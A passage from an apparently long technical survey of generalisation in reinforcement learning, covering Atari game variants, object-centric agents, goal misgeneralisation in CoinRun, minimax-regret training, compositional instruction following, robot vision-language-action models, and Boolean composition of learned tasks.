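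The table gives average scores on the original game and on the variant, for eight of the 15 games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent waits | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
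| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist* and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the researchers suspect either fatigue or a habit of following routes that were safe only in the old maze, which would be a form of overfitting. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel agents, but it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Its average across all 17 games and their variants stayed above the level of professional game testers because it had started so far above them.

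The HackAtari team suggest that IMPALA was more robust because of how it collects and reuses experience, but no experiment isolates that factor. A larger network may also explain the result, since IMPALA-CNN helped so much in CoinRun. The HackAtari paper's main text says that only IMPALA had the larger network, but its appendix says that the PPO agents had one of the same style.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

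The study measures the change in each player's score relative to random play:

change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

O and V are the player's scores on the original and the variant, and R_O and R_V are the scores of random play on each. In *Pong*, random play scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO's change is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, a loss of 85 per cent, while people gained 55 per cent. But their scores on the variant were close, at −15 for PPO and −12.2 for people, because people had played the original badly. In *Boxing*, people scored below random play on both versions, yet the formula gives them an improvement of 53 per cent. Some of the 13 improvements are therefore weak evidence of adaptation. The estimates are also rough, because some games had as few as eight players. The clearest gains are in games such as *Freeway* and *Kangaroo*, where people's scores at least doubled.

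The conditions also favoured people. They had 15 minutes on the variant, so they could adapt in context by learning from their mistakes. The agents were tested on zero-shot generalisation, with frozen weights and only the last four frames as input. Everyone played the original first, so part of any gain on the variant may come from half an hour's practice with the controls. A control group that kept playing the original would have shown how much. People may also have known what to expect, since the instruction page for *Freeway* stated that all the cars were stopped.

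The human players also brought knowledge from outside the game. Someone who has crossed a road knows how to respond to a stationary car, but the agent has only seen cars move. ARC-AGI-3, covered in a later section, tests people on games they have never seen, which reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

The comparison supports the claim that the changes are easy for a player with human knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that people learn a game better than agents do from the same experience. Testing that would require scoring people's first attempt at the variant, or letting the agents train on it for a while too. People also did not always outscore the agents after the change. In the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, an agent related to DQN scored 1,412, about twice the human average.

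The agents' drops in performance matter regardless of how people perform, and a later study found them again. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. Editing a game's memory can change only what is stored there. It can remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo*, for instance, but not move the ladders, whose positions are stored elsewhere. With the rewritten code, researchers can change ladders, sprites, rules and rewards directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse on most variants, including simplifications and sprite changes that didn't affect gameplay.

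This replication is limited because it comes largely from the same group and covers one algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, so a drop in score is hard to interpret unless the benchmark separates changes in appearance, dynamics and reward.

### Objects instead of pixels

An agent that works from pixels has to learn that a patch of colour is a ball. For object-centric agents, a separate program finds the objects on the screen and passes on their types and positions, either as a list of numbers or as a simplified image with the background removed. The ball's colour then makes little difference, as long as the program still recognises the ball.

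The results in HackAtari mostly fit this expectation. When the player in *Boxing* turned red, the PPO agent that worked from pixels fell from 99 to −1, while one whose input showed only the objects fell from 94 to 80. The same kind of input also helped in the LazyEnemy variation of *Pong*, where the score fell only from 18 to 12. On most changes to gameplay, however, the object-centric agents' scores still dropped sharply. Their input identifies the objects on the screen, but reward still determines which ones they use. With the cars stopped in *Freeway*, the agent that did well in *Boxing* and *Pong* dropped from 33 crossings to 0, and in *Kangaroo* without dangers the object-centric agents all scored 0.

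SCoBots lost the least, about 20 per cent overall and less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. These agents choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on properties of the objects, which a person can read and check. In some games, their robustness came with lower scores. In *Boxing*, they scored 51 both before and after the colour change, about half of what PPO scored on the original.

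How a program describes the objects matters too. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most such agents receive positions measured from a corner of the screen. In *Asterix*, the player collects cauldrons on several platforms. With the player at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5), the right move is the same as with the player at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9), but the network receives different numbers and has to learn the response twice. Their remedy is to subtract the position of a chosen object, the anchor, from every other position:

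Δp_i = p_i − p_anchor

The cauldron is at (0, 5) in both cases when its position is measured from the player. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari variants of 10 of them. An agent built on a transformer, the architecture behind language models, lost 30 per cent of its performance with absolute positions but only 4 per cent with relative ones. A simpler network lost 62 per cent and 7 per cent respectively.

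These figures are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they seem, because an ordinary pixel agent lost only 7 per cent on the same variants. Those variants must have been much easier than the 15 in the human study. Relative positions showed a clearer benefit when the researchers shifted the whole picture by a few pixels. The pixel agent lost 88 per cent and the transformer with absolute positions lost half. Relative positions stay the same when everything moves together, so the shift did not affect the transformer that used them.

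The method also needs a person to pick a sensible anchor. In a simple game of tag, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode with the player as anchor, but only 1.4 times with a fixed landmark and 0.7 times with an irrelevant moving object. With the right anchor, an agent trained among five distracting objects did equally well among ten. All of these experiments assumed perfect object detection, which is possible when reading the game's memory but not when using a camera.

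### The moved coin

In *Pong* with a waiting opponent, the agent loses its skill and misses the ball. A shortcut can also leave the skill intact but send the agent to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, with CoinRun as the main example.

PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more levels than IMPALA-CNN had needed to nearly close the generalisation gap. When the coin then appeared in random places, the agents still jumped over pits and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The pits and enemies had varied widely across the training levels, but the coin's position had never changed.

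Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its capabilities in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one the reward describes. In a capability failure, by contrast, it dies, gets stuck or moves aimlessly. Their formal test compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

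In the first sum, R runs over possible goals, and η(R) is the prior probability of each. In the second, d runs over fixed rules for reacting to what is immediately in view. If the reward is low but p_agent is on average larger than p_device, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. The researchers tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative logarithms of p_agent and p_device were 14.1 and 30. A smaller number means a better fit, so the path looked goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point, they were 72 and 69, slightly favouring the device explanation. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so the researchers had to judge the behaviour in CoinRun by other means.

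Counting collected coins can be misleading, because an agent heading right will sometimes run into one by chance. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that moved right at random, sometimes jumping. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could account for the whole difference of under four points.

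The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just running right, so Langosco and colleagues tested it with a wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. PPO's value function had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimate of the return was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

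Other games produced other substitutes:

- After training in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner, a mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training made either choice wrong, so the result mainly shows that the network favoured colour over shape.
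- In a maze with keys and chests, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

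In the last case, collecting keys had been a common step towards reward, but never a perfect stand-in for opening chests. It was probably easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests.

### How many levels must break the pattern?

One remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and moving it in more levels reduced the problem further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

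The maze required more variation. When the cheese appeared at random within a small region at the top right, the mouse still used location as a guide, and this continued until the region was quite large. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and a designer who doesn't know which shortcut to expect won't know what to vary.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that would find the important levels by itself. They explain why ordinary training can fail even when it includes such levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best achievable. Training never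 finds the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and ε is at least α, it may end with the corner-seeking policy.

The alternative uses regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a level θ and what the policy π gets there:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the average return. Minimax training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as large as possible. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret could then be close to 1 instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. The rarity of a level in the original training set no longer matters.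 (The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. With hidden information the guarantee is slightly weaker.)

In practice, training can only approximate the adversary. One method samples levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret for further practice. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary random sampling in three grid worlds, one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

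With ordinary training, agents needed about 10 per cent of their training levels to be unusual to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL did remarkably well in all three tasks at every non-zero share of unusual levels when it used the exact best achievable return.

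That calculation is possible only for simple games. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has had on the level. In the keys and chests game, chests were rare in the unusual levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by luck, and the method underestimated the agent's regret on those levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

If α is zero, storing difficult levels can't help, because the agent never sees a level that distinguishes the two goals. ACCEL overcame this only when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward function must also be correct in the new levels. If the designers had written it to reward reaching the corner because the cheese was always there, the adversary would gain nothing by moving the cheese.

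## New pairings of colour and shape in a navigation task

The CoinRun agents could ignore the coin because running right earned the same reward. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) blocked this kind of shortcut by giving agents instructions such as "red sphere" and adding objects that fit only half of the description. They also kept some pairs of colour and shape out of training, so every word in the test was familiar and only the pairing was new.

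### The room and the agent

The task takes place in a simulated rectangular room. A door, a window, a shelf and a human figure are always in the same places and can serve as landmarks. In each episode four objects appear at four fixed spots, and one matches the instruction. The others may share its colour or its shape but never both, so an agent that uses only the colour word will sometimes go to the wrong object.

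| | capsule | cube | cylinder | prism | sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | held out | practised | practised | practised | practised |
| **green** | practised | held out | practised | practised | practised |
| **blue** | practised | practised | held out | practised | practised |
| **yellow** | practised | practised | practised | held out | practised |
| **black** | practised | practised | practised | practised | held out |

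The agent gains 10 points for reaching the target. It loses 1 point for touching a wall, 3 for touching a wrong object, and 10 for running out of time after 500 steps. Lin and colleagues count a task as learned once the average over 100 episodes is at least 9. That average can mean a success rate of 100 per cent or 95 per cent, not just 90, because an agent averages 9 if it always reaches the target but touches a wall once per episode, or if it never touches a wall or wrong object but runs out of time in one episode out of 20.

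The agent sees the room from its own position as a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which passes through three convolutional layers. The instruction is one-hot encoded as two lists of five numbers, one for colour and one for shape, each with a 1 for the word given and 0 everywhere else. A further layer mixes the instruction with the image features and passes the result to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The network then outputs a probability for each of four actions (forward, back, turn left, turn right) and an estimate of the return. The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), works much like PPO but doesn't limit the size of each update.

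The one-hot encoding helps the agent somewhat, because it gives colour and shape in separate lists. The agent only has to learn what each part of an instruction refers to in the image, not that the instruction has two parts.

### Learning the pairs

Lin and colleagues trained three agents, as in every condition, and tested them on the held-out pairs after every 100 training episodes. The agents needed about 67,000 episodes to reach the criterion on the 20 training pairs and 95,000 on the five held-out pairs. They never trained on the held-out pairs, so the later improvement came from more practice with the same 20. In the Procgen game Heist, by contrast, longer training on the same levels only widened the gap between performance on those levels and on unseen ones.

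Agents had passed similar tests years before Lin and colleagues presented their results as the first of their kind. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained agents on about 90 per cent of the possible pairings of 40 shapes and 13 colours, and the agents could follow instructions that used the rest. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, repeated the test with two objects in the room, so that guessing would succeed half the time. Their agents chose correctly in 97 per cent of cases. The newer part of Lin and colleagues' work is the comparison of ways to prepare an agent for unseen pairs.

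### Teaching single words first

In one comparison, agents first trained with one-word instructions. If the instruction was "blue", the agent had to find the only blue object, whatever its shape, and if it was "cube", the only cube, whatever its colour. The agents then moved on to instructions that paired a colour with a shape. The table gives the number of episodes in thousands.

| Training | Single words | Pairs, until criterion on training pairs | Pairs, until criterion on held-out pairs | Total for held-out pairs |
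|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 0 | 67.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 173.5 |

Lin and colleagues describe this as a 100-fold speed-up on the training pairs and a 20-fold speed-up on the held-out ones. Those figures exclude the 168,000 episodes of pretraining. With pretraining included, the agents that started with single words needed 1.8 times as many episodes as those trained on pairs from the start. The speed-up is useful only to someone who already has an agent trained on single words, or who needs such an agent for other tasks.

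It is also unclear how much of the speed-up in Lin and colleagues' experiment comes from knowing the words. Some of it is probably due to general skills the agent learned during pretraining, such as telling objects from walls and walking towards objects. Hermann and colleagues had measured the effect of such skills by teaching 20 new shape words to three groups of agents. Agents that already knew two words, "ball" and "tv", learned the new ones notably faster than agents with no training, and agents that knew 20 other shapes were faster still.

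Hermann and colleagues also found that agents didn't need single-word lessons. Agents trained only on pairs generalised to new pairs after fewer training examples than agents trained on a mixture of pairs and single words. The researchers suggest this is because an episode with a two-word instruction contains more information.

A harder test provides the stronger argument for single words. Lin and colleagues put two objects of the same colour at each of the four spots and gave agents three-word instructions such as "red cube cylinder". No agent had trained on this task. The researchers sorted the combinations into familiar and unseen ones by their overlap with the training pairs. The table gives the average reward.

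| Training | Episodes (thousands) | Familiar | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −29.15 | −36.48 |
| Pairs only | 67.4 | 2.84 | −5.10 |
| Pairs only, for longer | 168.6 | −8.27 | −23.20 |
| Single words only | 168 | 1.19 | −4.02 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168 + 0.6 | 5.49 | 5.55 |

Only the agents with both stages of training got a positive reward on unseen combinations, and their 5.5 points were still well below the criterion of 9. The amount of training doesn't explain their advantage, because agents that practised pairs for just as long did far worse. The reward of those agents on unseen combinations fell from −5.1 to −23.2 as they trained for longer, though the size of the fall is uncertain because the three agents in that condition varied widely (the standard deviation was about 10 points). They also got worse at following single-word instructions.

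Lin and colleagues suggest that learning single words gives the agent a richer internal representation. Seven dimensions were needed to capture 90 per cent of the variation in the LSTM's activity after both stages of training, compared with three after training on pairs alone. Another possible explanation is that an agent trained only on pairs comes to depend on receiving exactly one colour and one shape. A three-word instruction breaks that pattern because it has two 1s in the shape list, and single-word training at least exposes the agent to more than one form of instruction. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no agent was trained on a mixture of formats without the single-word stage.

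### Determiners and prepositions

*Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025) extends the task to a larger vocabulary. One version of the room uses eight determiners, as in "few yellow cubes" or "those green cylinders", where "those" means the ones further from the human figure. Another uses eight prepositions, as in "green capsule on red cube". The agent is much the same, but the criterion is now a success rate of 80 per cent over 1,000 episodes. Choosing at random among the four targets would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

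The episode counts here include every stage of training. Agents that started with all eight determiners needed 870,000 episodes, while those that learned four first needed 770,000. The order mattered much more for prepositions. Agents that started with all eight had still not learned them after 3.5 million episodes, while those that learned two, then four, then eight reached the criterion after 2.18 million.

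Every agent that had reached the criterion, including those that started with all eight determiners, scored between 76 and 79 per cent on held-out instructions, almost as high as in training. Staged training therefore helped agents learn the task, but there is no sign that it made them generalise better once they had learned it. The agents that failed to learn the prepositions scored 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

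Lin, Kumar and Tan then combined determiners and prepositions in instructions such as "a red cube above many black cubes". An agent that already knew the prepositions got 100,000 more episodes in this world and succeeded in 53 per cent of test episodes. Since there were 120,000 training instructions, it couldn't have practised them all. This is less than full mastery, but about twice the rate of guessing. (The section on language models returns to teaching basic skills before combinations.)

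### Word vectors from text and from images

One-hot encoding treats all words as equally different from one another. A pretrained text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers called vectors, can give related words similar vectors. Lin and colleagues compared three encoders with the one-hot version:

- An encoder that starts with random weights and learns along with the agent.
- BERT, a language model trained only on text.
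- CLIP, trained on images with captions so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

The weights of BERT and CLIP stayed fixed while the agent learned. The table gives the thousands of episodes needed to reach the criterion.

| Encoder | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 67.4 | 94.8 |
| Trained from scratch | 116.2 | 185.9 |
| BERT | 109.0 | not reached by 200 |
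| CLIP | 56.2 | 72.6 |

CLIP cut the training needed for the held-out pairs by 23 per cent. The agents with BERT averaged 8.5 on these pairs when training stopped, so they learned slowly but were not far from the criterion.

The likely reason is that the two encoders learned different things about colour words. "Red" and "blue" occur in much the same sentences, so training on text alone does little to separate them. CLIP was also trained on pictures, and those that go with "red" look different from those that go with "blue", so its training separates the two words. When Lin and colleagues plotted the vectors for the 25 instructions after 50,000 episodes, CLIP's were arranged by colour in one direction and by shape in the other, while BERT's overlapped heavily. An agent that uses CLIP's vectors and has learned to respond to "black cube" and "red sphere" therefore has most of what it needs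 to respond to "black sphere".

The poor result for the encoder trained from scratch is harder to interpret. This encoder passes on only the average of the 512 numbers for each word, which leaves very little room to represent five colours and five shapes. A better design might have done as well as the one-hot version.

With CLIP, agents can also be given words that never occurred in their training. Lin and colleagues' agents averaged 6.9 points when tested on orange, cyan, pink, purple and white objects. A one-hot agent can't attempt this test because its list has no place for a sixth colour. The new colours are unseen primitives rather than new pairings. The result doesn't prove that CLIP's training on images was essential, since the researchers report no score for BERT on these colours.

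CLIP itself has trouble with new pairings. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tested how well several models recognise colours and shapes in unseen combinations. A classifier built from an image generator did better than CLIP on these combinations and overfitted less to its training data. An agent that relies on CLIP may have the same weakness in scenes more complicated than a few plain shapes in a room.

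Text-only vectors are more useful when a new word means the same as an old one. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find and lift one of two everyday objects, then replaced the noun with a synonym, such as "cushion" for "pillow". Agents with BERT succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for agents with a random vector for each word, which was no better than guessing. In a second task, agents had to put one object on another. When both nouns were replaced, agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time with BERT and 15 per cent with random vectors. BERT tends to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar sentences, which helps with "cushion" and "pillow" but probably makes "red" and "blue" harder.

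### What the agent sees while it learns

The 2019 study by Hill and colleagues kept the agent's design nearly constant and changed its surroundings. It had a convolutional vision network, one LSTM for the words of the instruction and another for memory. (The next section discusses how the design of the convolutional layers affects agents that follow logical instructions.)

In one experiment, the agents learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. They then lifted the others almost perfectly when told to. They also placed objects on a bed or a tray with over 90 per cent accuracy, though they had previously only lifted those objects. The simulator makes this easier than in reality, because lifting a mug in it takes nearly the same movements as lifting a book.

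"Not" was much harder. The instruction "find not a box" tells the agent to go to whichever of two objects is not a box. Agents learned to find every object, but practised "not" with only some of the words. The table gives the results for eight words they had not practised with "not".

| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
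| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six words, the agents did worse than chance because they tended to go to the object they should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as "one of the other five things". With 100 words, a list of alternatives for each word is harder to remember, and a general rule becomes easier to learn by comparison.

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024) and *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots that learned language and movement together also did better on unpractised pairs of verb and noun when they had trained on a larger set of pairs. The robots used a learning method based on predicting their own sensations, so the benefit of variety isn't limited to ordinary reinforcement learning.

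Hill and colleagues also compared the 3D room with a flat grid seen from above. In training, agents put three objects on a bed but only lifted seven others. In the test, they had to put those seven on the bed.

| Surroundings | Success with the seven objects |
|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 63% |

Most of the difference came from centring the view on the agent. A centred view can also hide distant squares, so the researchers tried a larger centred view that always showed the whole room. Success was about the same, at 64 per cent, so the hidden squares weren't the cause. When the agent is always at the centre of the image, a bed to its left always appears in the left half. Measuring positions from the player had a similar benefit for the object-centric Atari agents in the previous section.

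In this task, then, the 3D room was hardly better than a centred grid. The colour and shape test is also inconclusive, because the agents' 97 per cent in 3D was not significantly better than 91 per cent in a grid. A comparison with still images gives better evidence that rich surroundings help. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier, with almost the same network as the agent, to predict from the first image of each episode whether the left or right object matched an instruction such as "find a red ball". On held-out pairs it was right 80 per cent of the time, while an agent that could walk up to the objects was right every time. Seeing each object from many distances and angles may work like data augmentation. But the classifier also learned from correct answers rather than from rewards, as the agent did, and it was already slightly worse on its training pairs (95 per cent against 100).

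The regular structure of the instructions might also have taught the agents to separate colour from shape. To check this, Hill and colleagues built a grid task in which agents collected objects of one type, such as red squares. Some agents received the name of the type, while the others had to try an object and see whether it earned a reward. Both groups handled new pairs of colour and shape, and after enough training the difference between them was negligible. Language therefore isn't necessary for this kind of generalisation, nor is it sufficient, according to *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes building the network from modules that interact sparsely.

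### Coloured cubes and pretrained robots

Recent tests of held-out pairs often use vision-language-action models. These are large networks, pretrained on images and text, that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. Most learn the movements by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, without reward, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the agents above.

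*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest modern counterpart to the colour and shape table. A simulated robot arm picks up one of four coloured cubes and places it on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations, 50 per pair, cover only the four pairs in which cube and plate have the same colour, and the test uses the other 12 pairs. The table gives success rates for three models after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network and after CRAFT, the researchers' own method.

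| Model | Demonstrated pairs, ordinary | New pairs, ordinary | New pairs, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 8.4% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100% | 2.8% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 72.1% |

Large pretrained models do much worse here than a small network trained from scratch in 2023. The choice of pairs probably explains much of the gap. In Lin and colleagues' room, red occurred with four different shapes, so an agent had to use both words. Here, the rule "put the cube on the plate of its own colour" fits every demonstration. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 followed this rule on a physical robot. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it put it on the blue plate. It succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts at new pairs, compared with 43 of 60 after CRAFT.

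CRAFT takes an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to a new pair. No demonstration shows the right movement for that combination, but another demonstration shows the step that the new instruction requires, such as placing a cube on the green plate. The network is built to compute one vector for the step it should carry out and another for the state of the scene. CRAFT combines the step vector from the altered instruction with the scene vector from the other demonstration, and trains the network to produce the movement in that demonstration. This teaches the network to follow the instruction even when the image suggests a familiar pair.

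More variety in the demonstrations doesn't always solve the problem. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a small model, SmolVLA, to grasp one of five objects on a table. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during the test. Success fell from 44 per cent with the training placements to 0 with the test placements. The arm ended up near the right object in every episode with training placements, but in only 2 per cent of test episodes. The model had evidently learned where each object usually was. It kept some of its skill at grasping, and still grasped something in 31 per cent of test episodes.

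In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between skill and choice of target. Five current models succeeded in 86 to 98 per cent of their original tasks, but in only 9 to 39 per cent when one element changed, such as the object or its destination. A quarter of these tests used an unseen object, so not all of them were new combinations of familiar parts. When a separate program guided the arm to the right object and then handed back control, the models could often finish the task, and success rose by up to 57 percentage points without retraining.

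Reinforcement learning may improve such models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, fine-tuned the robot model OpenVLA either on demonstrations or with PPO. PPO did moderately better with new objects and wordings, and much better when objects started in new positions or moved during the task. The two methods did equally well with new backgrounds and textures. The study didn't separately test new pairings of familiar cubes and plates, and PPO wouldn't necessarily help with those. If the robot only practised putting cubes on plates of the same colour, it would earn just as much reward by matching the colours as by following the instruction.

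## Instructions written in logic

Training an agent on English instructions requires people to write many instructions and a way to reward each one. When instructions are in a formal language, a program can generate them and calculate the rewards. For example, it can build "Reach A, then B, and never touch C" from three places, an order and a prohibition, then check at every step whether the agent has completed the instruction, violated it or still has something left to do. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) drew one set of tasks from more than 5 × 10³⁹ possibilities, so nearly every test instruction was a new combination of terms the agent already knew.

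### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) showed in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* how an agent can solve logical combinations of tasks it has already learned, with no further training. Each episode ends when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of goals, for example by picking up an object. The tasks differ only in which goals earn the high reward.

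Suppose an agent has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares, and now has to collect a blue square. An ordinary value function represents only the value of reaching the best available goal, which is often the nearest. If the nearest blue object is a circle and the nearest square is purple, neither task's value function has information about the blue square.

The remedy is an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which keeps a separate value for every goal g. It gives the return for taking action a in state s and then heading for g by the best route. Ending up at a different goal costs a penalty so large that it never pays. To carry out a task, the agent takes the action with the highest value for any goal:

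π(s) = argmax over a of [max over g of Q̄(s, g, a)]

Combining two tasks A and B then takes only arithmetic:

Q̄(A or B) = max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

Q̄(A and B) = min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

Q̄(not A) = Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A

Q̄_all belongs to the task in which every goal earns the high reward, and Q̄_none to the task in which none does.

In the following example, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for a wanted object and −0.1 for an unwanted one. The table gives the value of going to each object from the agent's current position.

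| Object | Steps away | Blue | Square | Blue or square | Blue and square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Purple square | 3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Purple circle | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Blue square | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 |

For "blue and square", the highest value in the column is 1.4, so the agent walks past three nearer objects to the blue square. For "blue or square", it takes the blue circle. The "not blue" value of the purple circle is its value when every goal counts (1.6), plus its value when none does (−0.5), minus its "blue" value (−0.5), which gives 1.6. The values for "neither blue nor square" are the minimum of the "not blue" and "not square" values, and the agent goes to the purple circle, which neither of the two learned tasks rewarded.

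An agent that has learned K suitably chosen base tasks can solve 2^(2^K) tasks, so two base tasks are enough for 16. Nangue Tasse and colleagues checked this in a grid of four rooms and then in a video game with squares and circles in three colours. In the game, a version of DQN learned "blue" and "square" from the screen image. The agent then collected the right objects when the two were combined with "and", "or" and "one but not both".

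These successes are weaker evidence of generalisation than the number of tasks suggests, because the agent has already learned to reach every goal. Each row of the table contains only two different numbers, one for when the object is wanted and one for when it isn't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) that this always holds under the algebra's assumptions, so an agent needs only Q̄_all and Q̄_none, however many goals there are. A program works out which goals the formula selects and looks up the matching value for each. In the video game, agents that also learned the base tasks did no better in the end.

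### When actions have uncertain results

The proofs assume that all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics and differ only in the rewards at the goals, and that every action has a predictable result. For a full Boolean algebra, each goal must also have just two possible rewards, high or low.

Predictability matters because the method plans for one goal at a time. Suppose one action reaches A 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends at an unwanted goal, while another reaches A or B with equal probability. For the task "A or B", the second action always succeeds. But reaching B counts as a failure when calculating the values for A, and vice versa, so the second action gets a low value for both goals. When the agent takes the maximum of the two values for each action, it chooses the first action, which fails 20 per cent of the time.

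Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that in some environments with chance events, every non-empty set of goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, and no small collection of value functions can cover them all.

The loss may be much smaller in practice. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent sometimes slip in a random direction in the four rooms, the combined policies stayed optimal or very close to it. They also tried extra rewards along the way and tasks with different end states, and most combinations still worked about as well. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested a larger grid with 16 goals and slips in up to half of all moves. Performance was near the optimum when slips were rare but fell as they became common. The original method's performance fell more than the look-up method's, possibly because each "not" combines the errors of three learned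 value functions.

### Instructions about order

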